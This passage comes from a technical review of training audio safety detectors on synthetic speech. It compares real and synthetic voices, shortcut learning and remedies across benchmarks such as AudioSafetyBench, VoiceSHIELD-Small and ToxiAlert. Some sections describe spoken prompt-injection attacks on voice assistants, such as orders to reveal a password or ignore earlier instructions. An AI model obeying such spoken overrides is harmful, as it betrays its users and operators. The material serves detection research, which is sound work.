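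These figures can't all be right, because a score that requires two correct answers can't be higher than the score for either one alone. Yet AudioGuard scores 0.890 on the ElevenLabs voices, where SoundGuard alone scores 0.790, and 0.913 on the Nemotron set, where TextGuard alone scores 0.862. Kang and colleagues don't explain the conflict. They may have scored the components differently, but until someone resolves this, the averages are best read as approximate.

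Synthetic test voices are a bigger limitation for some harms than for others. Someone who clones a politician's voice produces synthetic speech, so AudioSafetyBench tests something close to the actual attack, at least for the cloning tools it includes. It is further from the task of detecting when a real child is speaking, because its child voices are synthetic, and *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* notes that synthesised children's speech differs from real children's speech in prosody and articulation.

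The choice of clips also affects how hard a test is. To test for false positives, Kang and colleagues paired 4,275 unsafe English clips with as many harmless ones that contain alarming words or sounds, such as news reports and safety training. This is much harder than a test that uses weather requests as the harmless clips. However, they kept only clips on which three annotators agreed, which removes the borderline cases that a moderator would see.

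### What the Nemotron audio set adds

A high score on an outside collection would be more reassuring if the collection contained human speech, but there is little sign that Nemotron Content Safety Audio does. Kang and colleagues trace it to *Aegis2.0* (2025), a text dataset that covers 12 main categories of risk and nine finer ones in people's exchanges with language models. This dataset is unrelated to the Aegis tests of voice agents. Kang and colleagues describe the audio as a test set labelled by speaker and type of violation but don't explain who or what spoke the sentences.

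AudioGuard's score of 0.913 on this set shows that it works on sentences its developers didn't choose, but not how well it works on human voices. The sentences may also differ from what people say aloud if they come from a text dataset.

### Training on a recogniser's mistakes

A classifier trained on clean text may stumble over a transcript with wrong words and no punctuation. To prepare TextGuard for this, Kang and colleagues passed its training texts through speech and back. The car passenger's request from the start of this report would go through these steps:

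1. Start with the written sentence "Tell me how to get into my ex's phone without her knowing", labelled harmful.
2. Have TTS software read it aloud.
3. Have a recogniser transcribe the audio. It might write "my exes phone".
4. Give this transcript the original label and train TextGuard on it.

After enough examples, TextGuard should treat "my exes phone" much as it treats the correct spelling. On the speech part of AudioSafetyBench, the method raised TextGuard's accuracy on words from 0.902 to 0.936, removing about 35% of the errors, and on the ElevenLabs voices from 0.932 to 0.959, removing about 40%. This is a large improvement for a method that needs no new labels.

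However, the method trains TextGuard on the mistakes that a recogniser makes with synthetic voices. A hurried speaker in a noisy car might lead the recogniser to write "my next phone" instead. If the TTS voices never cause that mistake, TextGuard isn't trained on it. The test doesn't cover it either, because Kang and colleagues used synthetic voices for both training and evaluation.

This kind of training also cannot correct for some mistakes. If the round trip produced the harmless question "Tell me how to get my next phone without her knowing", step 4 would label it harmful, and TextGuard would learn to flag harmless requests. Such cases should be rare when the recogniser makes few errors and become more common as it makes more.

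An and colleagues found that WhisperX made many more mistakes on human voices than on synthetic ones. Their classifier trained on transcripts of synthetic speech did no better on human voices than the one trained on the original sentences. The gain that Kang and colleagues measured on synthetic voices has therefore yet to appear on human ones.

A developer could improve on the TTS round trip without new recordings by running a recogniser over the labelled human speech in MuTox and adding those transcripts to the training data. Comparing the resulting classifier with one trained on the TTS round trip, using other human recordings as the test, would show how much it matters whether the recogniser's mistakes come from human or synthetic speech.

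### When the voice gives away the label

So far, the harmful and harmless clips in each training set have come from similar sources. But real harmless speech is much easier to collect than real harmful speech, so a developer might combine real harmless recordings with synthetic harmful ones. A detector could then classify every training clip correctly just by recognising synthetic speech. In use, it would flag harmless synthetic speech and miss threats spoken by real people.

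Researchers call this shortcut learning, meaning that a model relies on a cue that happens to go with the label in its training data. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from domain shift, in which conditions such as the phone line change and almost any model gets worse. Adding varied noise or phone effects to the training data can help with domain shift, but adding more data with the same accidental pattern won't remove a shortcut.

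A study of images describes the mechanism in a simple formula. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* (2026) treats a model's internal description of an input as a sum:

z = z(meaning) + z(source) + noise

In speech, z(meaning) would represent what was said, and z(source) would represent whether a person or a program produced it. If every harmful training clip is synthetic and every harmless one is real, both parts predict the label equally well. The detector will tend to rely on whichever part differs more between the two classes, and that may be the source. In the image study, the model learned older categories from synthetic pictures and newer ones from real photographs. When tested on real photographs of the older categories, it assigned most of them to the newer categories.

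The closest evidence from speech comes from Google's detector for the phrases "Hey Google" and "OK Google". In *Adversarial training of Keyword Spotting to Minimize TTS Data Overfitting*, Park, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) trained the detector on synthetic and real speech, varying the number of real recordings of the phrases. The training data always included real speech without the phrases. The researchers set each version to allow about one false activation every seven and a half hours and measured how often it missed the phrases in real speech.

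| Rate of sampling real recordings of the phrases | Real phrases missed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 18.11 |
| 1% of the full rate | 6.83 |
| 5% | 3.51 |
| 20% | 2.38 |
| Full rate | 1.81 |

When trained without real recordings of the phrases, the detector missed ten times as many phrases as when trained with all the real recordings. A simple classifier could also tell real from synthetic speech with 98% accuracy from the detector's internal values. This shows that traces of speech synthesis were available to the detector, but doesn't prove that it used them to make its decisions. Some of the extra misses could come from ordinary differences between synthetic and human voices.

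Park and colleagues then tried to remove the traces by penalising the detector during training whenever the second classifier could tell real speech from synthetic. With no real recordings of the phrases, this lowered the miss rate from 18.1% to an average of 17.0%. Sampling real recordings at 1% of the full rate lowered it to 6.8%. These results suggest that even a small collection of real harmful speech could help a harm detector more than correcting for the traces, though a fixed phrase is a much simpler target than harm.

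Traces of synthesis may remain even when a detector starts from an encoder trained on human speech. *Enhancing Synthetic Training Data for Speech Commands* (2024) found a detectable gap between real and synthetic commands in the output of encoders trained on unlabelled audio.

### Silence and noise can be clues too

A detector can tell synthetic clips from real ones by something other than the voice, such as the silence before it. Rubio and colleagues studied deepfake detectors, which are built to tell synthetic speech from real speech. They added four seconds of silence to the start of synthetic clips, leaving the voice unchanged. For one detector, a combined measure of misses and false alarms rose from 0.004 to about 0.26. The detector had apparently learned to associate certain lengths of opening silence with real and synthetic speech in its training set.

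A detector trained with silences trimmed from some clips was less sensitive to added silence, which raised its error measure from 0.20 to 0.30. But it did much worse on the original clips, so removing the shortcut also removed much of the apparent skill. Adding a second training collection with a similar imbalance in its silences only partly helped the first kind of detector, and added silence still raised its error measure from 0.006 to about 0.10.

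Background noise can have the same effect. *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity* (2026) shows that when noise differs between classes, a classifier may learn to separate them by the noise instead of the speech. Cleaning the audio may not help, because noise-removal software leaves its own traces in the recordings. The study instead recommends giving every class comparable noise.

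Protect avoids the crudest forms of these shortcuts because Avinash and colleagues made its harmful and harmless clips with the same pipeline and chose the delivery and noise at random. But the text could still leave a clue in the sound. A prompt injection may contain brackets, code or strings of capitals that TTS software misreads, so a detector could learn to treat garbled speech as a sign of an attack. A person speaking the same attack would phrase it more naturally, without the garbling.

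Researchers can check for all of these problems cheaply by having volunteers and TTS software read the same harmless sentences and comparing how often the detector flags each set. If it flags the synthetic versions much more often, it has probably learned to associate synthetic speech with harm. Repeating the test with harmful sentences would show whether the detector also misses more of the human versions than the synthetic ones.

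### VoiceSHIELD-Small: human voices in a studio

Hiring people to read the sentences might avoid the doubts about synthetic speech. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for attacks on voice assistants. Security researchers wrote malicious requests, such as instructions to reveal a password or ignore earlier orders, and professional actors recorded them in studios. With harmless requests added, the collection has 6,310 English clips averaging eight seconds.

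The detector runs each clip through the Whisper-small encoder, whose weights stay fixed, and averages the output over the whole clip. A small classifier then labels the clip safe or malicious. It labeled 99.16% of 947 test clips correctly, missing seven of the 300 malicious clips and flagging one of the 647 safe ones.

This test uses human voices, but it resembles a test on a single speech generator because the training and test clips come from one collection, with similar scripts and recording conditions. Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues divided the clips so that each part had the same share of malicious ones, but they don't mention keeping each actor's clips in only one part. The same voices may therefore appear in both training and testing.

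The wording may also have made the task easy. Their examples of safe requests include setting a timer and asking for a joke, which share few words with an order to reveal a system's hidden instructions. A harder test would include safe requests like that of a customer who has forgotten a password and urgently needs to reset it. AudioSafetyBench has synthetic voices but many more deliberately confusing harmless clips, so it is more realistic in this respect.

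Four of the seven missed clips had heavy background noise, such as restaurant sounds, two were very short, and one used a type of attack absent from training. The one false alarm involved a non-native accent and two people talking at once. These are ordinary conditions for a voice assistant, but they seem to have been rare in the collection, which Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues describe as studio-quality audio with little background noise.

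The study doesn't report how many test clips were noisy, and the overall score depends heavily on that number. If 30 of the 300 malicious clips were noisy, for example, the detector missed 13% of those and 1% of the rest. A service whose users mostly call from cars and restaurants would then have a miss rate much closer to 13% than to the reported 2.3%, even before accounting for phone compression and poor microphones, which the study didn't test.

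## What speech-recognition experiments show about training on synthetic speech

An and colleagues never trained a detector on human recordings, so we can't tell from their results how much better one would have done. Speech-recognition researchers have made the equivalent comparison with recognisers many times, training one copy on real speech and another on synthetic speech, then testing both on real speech. In experiments published between 2019 and 2026, the copy trained only on synthetic speech made from about 1.2 to more than 8 times as many errors as the copy trained on real speech. Adding five or ten hours of real recordings to the synthetic training data removed much of the difference.

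These experiments bear mainly on end-to-end harm detectors, since most cascades use a recogniser that has already learned from human speech.

### The same model, trained on real or synthetic speech

In *Speech Recognition with Augmented Synthesized Speech*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2019) ran an early version of the experiment at Google. They had a TTS system with many voices read the texts of LibriSpeech, a collection of 960 hours of audiobooks read by amateurs. They then trained recognisers on this synthetic copy together with different amounts of the real recordings. The table shows word error rates on clear and harder real recordings.

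| Real speech in training | Clear, with synthetic speech (%) | Clear, real speech only (%) | Harder, with synthetic speech (%) | Harder, real speech only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.44 | – | 66.10 | – |
| 10 hours | 16.91 | training failed | 43.10 | training failed |
| 100 hours | 9.25 | 12.46 | 30.58 | 34.00 |
| 460 hours | 6.28 | 6.30 | 22.52 | 22.41 |
| 960 hours | 4.58 | 4.77 | 13.78 | 13.89 |

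A recogniser trained only on synthetic speech had an error rate on clear speech almost seven times that of one trained on all 960 hours of real speech. Adding ten hours of real speech, about 1% of the collection, roughly halved that error rate. Synthetic speech helped when added to 100 hours of real speech but made little difference when added to 460 hours or more.

A harm detector outputs a label, so a closer comparison is an intent classifier, which identifies what a spoken command asks for. In *Using Speech Synthesis to Train End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding Models*, Lugosch, Meyer and colleagues (2019) trained one intent classifier on 22 synthetic voices and another on real speakers. On real commands, the first was right 94.9% of the time and the second 99.1%, so the classifier trained on synthetic speech made nearly six times as many errors. Recordings of three real speakers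 were more useful for training than all 22 synthetic voices.

This was also an easy test. The collection contains only 248 different sentences, all of which appear in both training and testing, and the encoder had already learned from LibriSpeech's human recordings. An end-to-end harm detector's encoder has often learned from human recordings too, but real threats and abuse aren't limited to a small, fixed set of sentences.

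These comparisons keep the test speech real and change the training speech, which shows what a developer would gain by collecting recordings. Measuring the transfer gap instead involves holding the detector fixed and changing the test speech, which shows how far to discount a good score on synthetic clips. Both require testing on real speech. *Evaluating Speech Synthesis by Training Recognizers on Synthetic Speech* (2023) argues that real speech varies more than synthetic speech, so a recogniser trained on real recordings could transcribe synthetic clips perfectly even if people hardly ever spoke that way.

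### More synthetic speech eventually stops helping

Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2024), in *Beyond Oversmoothing*, tested whether better TTS would make synthetic speech as useful as real speech for training a recogniser. They trained TTS models on increasing amounts of speech, then divided the recogniser's word error rate after training on synthetic speech by its rate after training on real speech. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two were equally useful.

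They compared two kinds of TTS model. One is trained to minimise its average error, which pushes it towards a bland, average delivery of each sentence. The other, a diffusion model, builds speech from random noise and can deliver the same sentence in many ways. The table shows the ratios for the largest number of speakers tested at each size.

| Hours used to train the TTS model | Error ratio, averaging model | Error ratio, diffusion model |
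|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.92 | 7.44 |
| 500 | 2.65 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 2.48 | 1.53 |
| 2,500 | 2.59 | 1.46 |
| 5,000 | 2.42 | 1.50 |

The diffusion model needed more data to become useful but then did much better, until it too stopped improving. Minixhofer and colleagues fitted a formula with two terms to these results, where D is the number of hours:

Error ratio = A × D^(−α) + B × D^(−γ)

For the diffusion model, α is 1.86, so the first term soon becomes negligible. But γ is only 0.06, so doubling the data then lowers the ratio by about 4%. Lowering the ratio from 1.46 to 1 would take about 550 times as much data (1.46 to the power 1/0.06), or 1.4 million hours. This fits their estimate of at least a million hours, which they call optimistic because it assumes the curve never flattens completely.

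Newer TTS software hasn't solved the problem. Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have*, used the recent model Qwen3-TTS to read out transcripts of 54 hours of bank calls, then added echo. Their recogniser had a word error rate of 10.27% after training on the real calls and 36.71%, or 3.6 times as high, after training on the synthetic ones. That ratio is worse than the best from 2024, though phone calls are probably harder to imitate than audiobooks.

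Invented words made up about four-fifths of the difference. The recogniser uses a language model to write its transcripts, and after training on synthetic speech it often kept writing after the caller had stopped, sometimes for dozens of words. Kumar and colleagues reduced the number of invented words by changing the training method. Ordinary training corrects a transcript one piece of a word at a time. In their method, the recogniser writes four transcripts of each clip, and training makes the more accurate ones more likely. Transcripts that run on score badly, so the recogniser learns to stop. This lowered the word error rate to 22.09% using the same synthetic speech for training.

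They used the same method to test different amounts of synthetic speech, with and without one hour of real calls.

| Hours of synthetic speech | Word error rate, no real speech (%) | Word error rate, one hour of real speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.21 | 24.60 |
| 5 | 33.82 | 24.20 |
| 10 | – | 19.91 |
| 25 | 22.11 | 16.77 |
| 54 | 22.09 | 20.32 |

Kumar and colleagues found that, without real speech, increasing the synthetic training speech from 25 hours to 54 made no difference. When the training data also included one hour of real speech, the same increase made the recogniser less accurate, perhaps because the real examples became too small a share of the data. The researchers don't report repeat runs, so chance may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

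How much synthetic training speech raises the error rate also depends on the recogniser. *On the Effect of Purely Synthetic Training Data* (Hilmes, Rossenbach and Schlüter, 2024) compared an older statistical recogniser with a modern neural one. On clear recordings, the older one's word error rate rose from 8.1% to 10.0% when synthetic speech replaced real speech in training, while the neural one's rose from 7.5% to 14.1%. The neural recogniser thus went from being the more accurate of the two to the less accurate, possibly because a more flexible model learns more of the TTS software's peculiarities. A harm-detector developer who has only synthetic speech might therefore do better to train a small classifier on a frozen encoder than to retrain the whole model.

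Hilmes and colleagues also had the TTS model read sentences that were not in its training data. The neural recogniser's word error rate then rose further, from 14.1% to 19.1%. Harmful sentences are likely to be new to a TTS model too, particularly one trained on audiobooks.

### What synthetic speech lacks

Unrealistic timing is one reason synthetic speech is worse than real speech for training recognizers. Rossenbach, Hilmes and Schlüter (2023), in *On the Relevance of Phoneme Duration Variability of Synthesized Training Data*, tested this by replacing parts of the text-to-speech process with information from real recordings. They passed real speech through only the last stage, which turns a picture of the sound's frequencies back into audio. The result sounded badly degraded to people, but training on it raised the word error rate only from 7.8% to 8.0%. Training on fully synthetic speech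 gave 15.3%, which fell to 11.2% when they supplied the true length of every speech sound.

Unrealistic timing accounted for more than half of the extra errors on clear recordings and about a third on harder ones. The TTS model made speech sounds too short on average and too uniform in length. Rossenbach and colleagues also stretched and shrank the sounds at random, changing neighbouring sounds by similar amounts, and this improved a recogniser trained on a mixture of real and synthetic speech.

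Training on too few voices can reduce accuracy even more. When Rosenberg and colleagues added a synthetic copy of LibriSpeech in a single high-quality voice to all the real recordings, the word error rate on clear speech rose from 4.77% to 13.55%. Adding a lower-quality copy in many voices instead brought the rate slightly below 4.77%. An and colleagues also trained their detector on a single voice, so a detector trained on several might have done better.

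Limited speaker variety is less of a problem with current software. Labrak and colleagues found that their synthetic bank callers differed more from one another than the real callers did, by an automatic measure of voice similarity. However, a person also says the same sentence differently on different occasions, and a collection with many distinct speakers can still have little of this variation.

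Recording conditions matter as well. In *Evaluating and reducing the distance between synthetic and real speech distributions*, Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2022) measured how far synthetic speech was from real speech in pitch, loudness, speaking rate, noise and echo. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much one set of values must be shifted to match the other. They then gave the TTS model more realistic values and added noise and echo to its output. The distance fell from 0.57 to 0.02 for pitch and from 1.97 to 0.08 for loudness, but the error ratio fell only from 3.66 to 3.31. Most of the problem must therefore lie in something that these averages over whole utterances don't capture. Adding noise and echo produced the largest single improvement.

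Labrak and colleagues found that adding echo lowered the error rate in every plain mixture of real and synthetic speech they tried. The echo also made the synthetic speech sound much worse, cutting its automatic naturalness score to 1.34, below even that of the real calls. Developers who discard rough-sounding clips may therefore be removing useful training material.

Synthetic pronunciation can also be too regular. *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (2026) swapped some speech sounds at random before generating the audio. These random swaps produced much of the benefit of training on synthetic accented speech, and swaps chosen to match the accent did little better. Varied pronunciation may be enough for training, even if real speakers don't vary in the same ways.

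A score for realism can miss these faults. Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025), in *TTSDS2*, rate TTS systems by comparing their speech with both real speech and noise:

Score = 100 × distance to noise / (distance to real speech + distance to noise)

Speech that is ten times as far from noise as from real speech scores about 91. The best systems score 91.8, while real recordings score 93.2 against other real recordings. But the score no longer covers recording conditions, which an earlier version included. The researchers checked it against listeners' ratings, not against the performance of models trained on the speech. *Learning from Real Stuttering* (2026) measures closeness to real speech separately from the variety that synthetic speech adds to a real collection, which is more relevant to a developer who plans to mix synthetic and real speech.

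### How much real speech is enough

Kumar and colleagues added different amounts of real bank calls to their 54 synthetic hours.

| Hours of real speech added | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22.09 |
| 1 | 20.32 |
| 5 | 15.51 |
| 10 | 14.03 |
| 25 | 13.03 |
| 54 | 12.61 |

Five hours gave 69% of the improvement that 54 hours did, and ten hours gave 85%. For harmful speech, even five hours is a lot. The English part of MuTox, for example, has only 3.4 hours of toxic audio.

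The study doesn't report how well five or ten hours of real speech would have worked alone, so we can't tell what the synthetic speech contributed at those amounts. By the end, the synthetic speech was making recognition worse. With the same training method, 54 hours of real speech alone gave a word error rate of 10.78%, almost two percentage points lower than the mixture.

Labrak and colleagues found the opposite on calls from the same collection. Adding a full set of synthetic calls with echo to all the real ones lowered the word error rate from 8.68% to 8.01%. Their recogniser was more accurate to begin with, as it had already trained on about 38 hours of speech on mixed subjects. Its word error rate on the bank calls was 10.90% before any further training, while Kumar and colleagues started from a recogniser trained on audiobooks, which had a rate of 66.44%. The two groups also used different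 training methods, so the starting point may not fully explain the different results.

From that better starting point, training on a mixture of one-tenth real speech and nine-tenths synthetic speech with echo gave an error rate of 10.26%, slightly better than no further training. Without the echo, the rate was 11.00%, slightly worse than no further training. Labrak and colleagues nearly matched the all-real result with a quarter of the real calls (about 13.6 hours) and all the synthetic ones. They needed an extra component that combines information from every layer of the language model, which lowered the error rate from 9.20% to 8.70%.

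Their results don't identify a best proportion of synthetic speech. Mixtures with 10% and 30% synthetic speech gave 8.46% and 8.45%, but 20% gave 8.85%, which suggests that differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance. In *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation* (2026), a study of air-traffic control radio, a 30% share worked best, and 50% and 70% gave no further improvement. The larger shares also left less real speech in each training step, so the effect of more synthetic speech can't be separated from the effect of less real speech.

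The source of the real speech matters too. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, training a recogniser on real recordings from a different collection of children's speech worked no better than training it on cloned voices from the target collection. The word error rates were 17.7% and 16.4% respectively. For a developer screening phone calls, a few hours of hateful speech from web videos may therefore not have the effect that real bank calls had for Kumar and colleagues.

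### Moving the real-speech correction to a new subject

Sometimes a developer has real recordings on one subject but only text on another. Su, Farn and colleagues (2024), in *Task Arithmetic can Mitigate Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Automatic Speech Recognition*, use the first subject to correct a model trained for the second. The method treats a model as a long list of weights, θ, and works as follows:

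1. Train one copy of a recogniser on real speech about the source subject and another on synthetic speech about it.
2. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's: τ = θ(source, real) − θ(source, synthetic).
3. Train a third copy on synthetic speech about the target subject.
4. Add a fraction λ of the difference to it: θ(new) = θ(target, synthetic) + λτ.

Suppose one weight is 0.50 after training on real source speech and 0.40 after training on synthetic source speech, so τ is 0.10. If the same weight is 0.70 in the third copy and λ is 0.5, the new weight is 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.75. τ is meant to capture how real speech differs from synthetic speech on any subject.

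Su and colleagues tested the correction method on SLURP, a collection of spoken requests to a virtual assistant, treating each of its 18 topics in turn as the target. The synthetic speech alone lowered the average word error rate from 27.13% to 21.16%. The correction then lowered it to 19.04%, a smaller relative improvement of 10.03%.

The effect of weight arithmetic also varied widely by subject. The error rate fell from 27.16% to 16.87% for general requests but rose from 15.45% to 20.38% for weather. Those results used the TTS model Bark. In a smaller test on four subjects, weight arithmetic improved the error rate by only 3.10% with XTTS and 1.86% with SpeechT5. On those subjects, XTTS without weight arithmetic had a lower average error rate (17.40%) than Bark with it (18.41%). A developer should therefore try a different TTS model before trying weight arithmetic.

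The best value of λ varied between recognisers. Choosing it reliably would require some real speech on the target subject, which the developer lacks. Still, the method could suit harm detection, with MuTox's recordings and TTS versions of their transcripts as the source. The target could be attacks on voice assistants, for which text is plentiful but recordings are scarce.

### Comparing the remedies

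The table ranks the main remedies by how much they reduced the word error rate on real speech. The tests used different recordings and recognisers, so small differences in rank mean little.

| Remedy | Before (%) | After (%) | Relative reduction (%) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward accurate whole transcripts | 36.71 | 22.09 | 40 | Kumar and colleagues |
| Add ten hours of real speech | 22.09 | 14.03 | 36 | Kumar and colleagues |
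| Use the true length of each speech sound | 15.3 | 11.2 | 27 | Rossenbach and colleagues |
| Double the width of the TTS model's layers | 14.1 | 10.5 | 26 | Hilmes and colleagues |
| Switch from Bark to XTTS | 20.70 | 17.40 | 16 | Su and colleagues |
| Add the weight correction | 21.16 | 19.04 | 10 | Su and colleagues |
| Add noise and echo | 47.2 | 44.0 | 7 | Minixhofer and colleagues |
| Add echo | 11.00 | 10.26 | 7 | Labrak and colleagues |

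The top remedy probably won't help a harm detector much. It mainly stops the recogniser from outputting words that weren't spoken, and a detector that outputs only a label can't make that error. True timings exist only for sentences that someone has already recorded, so the experiment that used them identifies a cause but not a practical remedy. Real speech is therefore the most promising remedy for harm detectors. Echo helps less but takes almost no effort to add, and the table's gain from real speech was measured with echo already in use.

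### Measuring wording shift separately

Most of these experiments use the same kind of text for training and testing, so they provide little evidence about wording shift. Raissi, Rossenbach and Schlüter (2025), in *Analysis of Domain Shift across ASR Architectures*, measured it by changing the words while keeping the voices the same. They trained several recognisers on real audiobooks and had a TTS model read out a set of audiobook test sentences. They adjusted how much the TTS model varied its delivery until the recognisers made about as many errors on the synthetic versions (word error rates of 5.9% to 6.0%) as on the original recordings (5.6% to 6.2%).

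Next, the same TTS model generated speech from medical texts and cards from the game Magic. On one set of medical texts, the error rate rose from 5.9% to 10.8% for a recogniser that works with individual speech sounds, and from 6.0% to 16.9% for one that works with pieces of words and uses all its previous output. The voices hadn't changed, so the new wording probably caused most of the rise, even though the recognisers used language models trained on medical text. On the Magic cards, the first recogniser did slightly better than on audiobooks and the second somewhat worse, which shows that unfamiliar wording isn't always harder to recognise.

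In the transfer gap equation, this experiment measures the second bracket, where the words change and the voices stay synthetic. Harm researchers could copy it without recordings of attacks. They would have volunteers read some of the dataset's sentences, adjust the TTS software until the detector made as many errors on the synthetic speech as on the volunteers' speech, and then have the software read transcripts of real attacks instead. The change in the error rate would estimate wording shift. The estimate could be wrong if the TTS software mispronounces slang or drug names that people say correctly, because those errors would look like an effect of wording. Measuring voice shift and channel shift would still require recordings of the attackers.

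Synthetic speech can help with wording shift when the developer knows what people will say. Rosenberg and colleagues added synthetic readings of the exact test sentences, in other speakers' voices, to their training data. This lowered the word error rate on clear real speech from 4.77% to 3.2%. Developers can't know attackers' sentences in advance, but the result suggests that transcripts of past attacks would be useful even without the audio.

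### Is a harm label easier to learn than a transcript?

A speech recogniser has to get every word right, but a harm label can still be correct when several words are misheard, as the whole-clip labels in An and colleagues' study were. By this argument, training on synthetic speech should reduce accuracy less for harm detectors than for recognisers.

But a label can depend on a single word, as it did when "ex's" became "next" in the car. A detector needs as much phonetic detail as a recogniser does to tell those two words apart.

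A label also gives a model less information during training than a transcript does. A transcript specifies the words and their order, whereas the label "harmful" fits anything the harmful clips have in common, including artefacts of the TTS software. A classifier may therefore be more likely than a recogniser to learn such artefacts from synthetic speech.

The few results for classifiers suggest that they make more errors when synthetic speech replaces real recordings in training. The intent classifier that Lugosch and colleagues trained on synthetic speech made nearly six times as many errors as the one trained on real speech. Google's detector for "Hey Google" missed the phrase in real speech ten times as often when its training included no real recordings of it. These ratios are large partly because the versions trained on real speech made so few errors. Harm is harder to judge, so a harm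 detector trained on real speech would make more errors, and the ratio would probably be smaller.

The effect is likely to depend on the type of harm. A detector trained on synthetic speech could work well on a rant full of slurs but badly on a calm request that is harmful only because of one word. Tests on real speech should report results for the two kinds of clip separately, because good results on rants could hide a high miss rate on calm requests.

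## Tone, emotion and accent

"I hope you get home safely" can be a kind wish or a threat, depending on how someone says it. A detector can learn that difference from synthetic speech only if the software's threatening tone resembles a person's. The resemblance is poor for emotion, and a classifier trained on synthetic emotional speech did no better than chance on one set of human recordings. Training on synthetic speech has worked much better for detecting which word a speaker stresses. The evidence on accents is even weaker than the evidence on emotion, because a comparison of "natural" and "synthetic" accents used software-generated speech for both.

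### When only the voice is harmful

*Beyond Content* presents a detector called ToxiAlert and the 32,561 English clips used to train and test it. Separate labels record whether the words are harmful and whether the manner of speaking is. Of the clips, 19,745 came from existing collections of human speech, and the other 12,816 came from DubbingX, a text-to-speech program with ready-made characters. For half of the synthetic clips, GPT-4o wrote sentences without openly harmful words, and the researchers picked characters likely to make them sound sarcastic, frightening or sexual.

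ToxiAlert puts two classifiers on top of a wav2vec 2.0 encoder, one for the type of harm and one for its source. The table shows its accuracy on clips that are harmful only because of how they are spoken, and how many such clips the whole dataset contains.

| Type of harm | Synthetic clips | Real clips | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 2,143 | 212 | 91.56 |
| Horror | 2,366 | 82 | 97.60 |
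| Sexual | 1,899 | 26 | 98.13 |

Synthetic speech makes up 95% of these clips (6,408 of 6,728), so the scores mainly show how well ToxiAlert recognises acted speech from one program. If a fifth of each group went into the test set, as the overall split suggests, the test included only about 64 real clips of this kind. ToxiAlert made about 59 errors overall, so it could have missed nearly nine-tenths of the real clips and still had the same scores. Separate scores for the real clips would show whether it did.

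The dataset also contains 6,408 harmless synthetic clips, which stop ToxiAlert from scoring well by labelling all synthetic speech harmful. They are only a partial control, though, because they use different sentences and a broader mix of speakers. GPT-4o wrote the harmful group's sentences to hint at dread, irony or sexual tension, so ToxiAlert could identify harmful clips from the wording or the choice of character. A stricter test would have the same character read the same sentence twice, once neutrally and once menacingly.

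Harm that lies only in the voice is also much rarer in the real clips, making up 41% of all toxic clips in the dataset but only 3% of the real ones (320 of 9,824). Many of the real clips are audiobooks and read sentences, in which people seldom threaten anyone. But *ToxicTone* (2025), a hand-labelled Mandarin collection, has a similar imbalance: annotators attributed toxicity to specific words almost 8,000 times and to a threatening tone about 560 times. A detector trained mostly on toxic voices could therefore label voices as toxic too often.

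### ToxiAlert on a real-speech test set

*Beyond Content* also reports how a version of ToxiAlert that outputs only "toxic" or "safe" did on DeToxy-B, a collection of labelled human speech. Ghosh, Lepcha and colleagues (2021), in *DeToxy*, assembled it from existing recordings. ToxiAlert had a recall of 80.94% and a balanced accuracy of 72.29%, which is the average of its accuracy on toxic clips and its accuracy on safe ones. That gives its accuracy on safe clips:

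2 × 72.29% − 80.94% = 63.64%

ToxiAlert therefore flagged about 36% of the safe clips. Since a quarter of the DeToxy-B clips are toxic, 57% of its flags were wrong. By the same calculation, GPT-4o Audio flagged 10% of the safe clips but caught only 49% of the toxic ones.

The false alarms may come from the two projects' different definitions of toxicity rather than from human voices. Ghosh and colleagues count speech as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion". ToxiAlert's categories also include horror, drugs, death and sensitive political or historical subjects, and one of its toxic examples is an audiobook clip that mentions slavery. The effect of these different definitions is visible in four collections that both projects labelled.

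| Collection | Toxic clips, Ghosh and colleagues | Toxic clips, *Beyond Content* |
|---|---|---|
| LJ Speech | 40 of 13,100 | 744 of 13,100 |
| VCTK | 50 of 44,583 | 703 of 44,257 |
| MELD | 142 of 13,708 | 718 of 13,847 |
| IEMOCAP | 274 of 10,087 | 439 of 10,039 |

*Beyond Content* counts nearly 19 times as many toxic clips in LJ Speech as Ghosh and colleagues do. Differences in how the projects selected and checked clips may explain some of this gap, but even a detector that had learned ToxiAlert's definition of toxicity perfectly would raise many false alarms on DeToxy-B.

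The results for a second detector also point to the training data. When trained on ToxiAlert's training clips, Ghosh and colleagues' detector flagged 34% of the safe clips, almost as many as ToxiAlert did. Its F1, averaged over toxic and safe clips, works out at about 63%. Ghosh and colleagues reported about 87% after training it on DeToxy-B's own clips, though they used a fuller version of the test set. The two sets of training data differ in sentences and labels as well as voices, so this comparison can't show how much of the drop in F1 comes from the voices.

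DeToxy-B is not a clean test of voice shift either. About 60% of ToxiAlert's clips are real, and some come from the same five collections as the test clips, so the same speakers may appear in both. About 85% of the usable test clips are read sentences from Common Voice, so they probably contain little harm that is only in the voice. Relabelling the roughly 555 false alarms under ToxiAlert's own definition could separate the causes. If most of them counted as toxic, the main problem would be the definition. If most were still safe, it would be the voices or wording.

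### Synthetic emotion is a poor substitute

*On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* offers a cleaner test because its human and synthetic speech use the same words. The researchers transcribed human recordings and had software speak the transcripts with the intended emotions. Listeners then removed clips in which the emotion was unclear. The researchers trained one copy of emotion2vec, a model for recognising emotion, on the human recordings and another on the synthetic versions. The table shows each copy's accuracy.

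| Test set | Trained on human speech (%) | Trained on synthetic speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP, human | 71.28 | 55.67 |
| IEMOCAP, synthetic | 49.58 | 89.20 |
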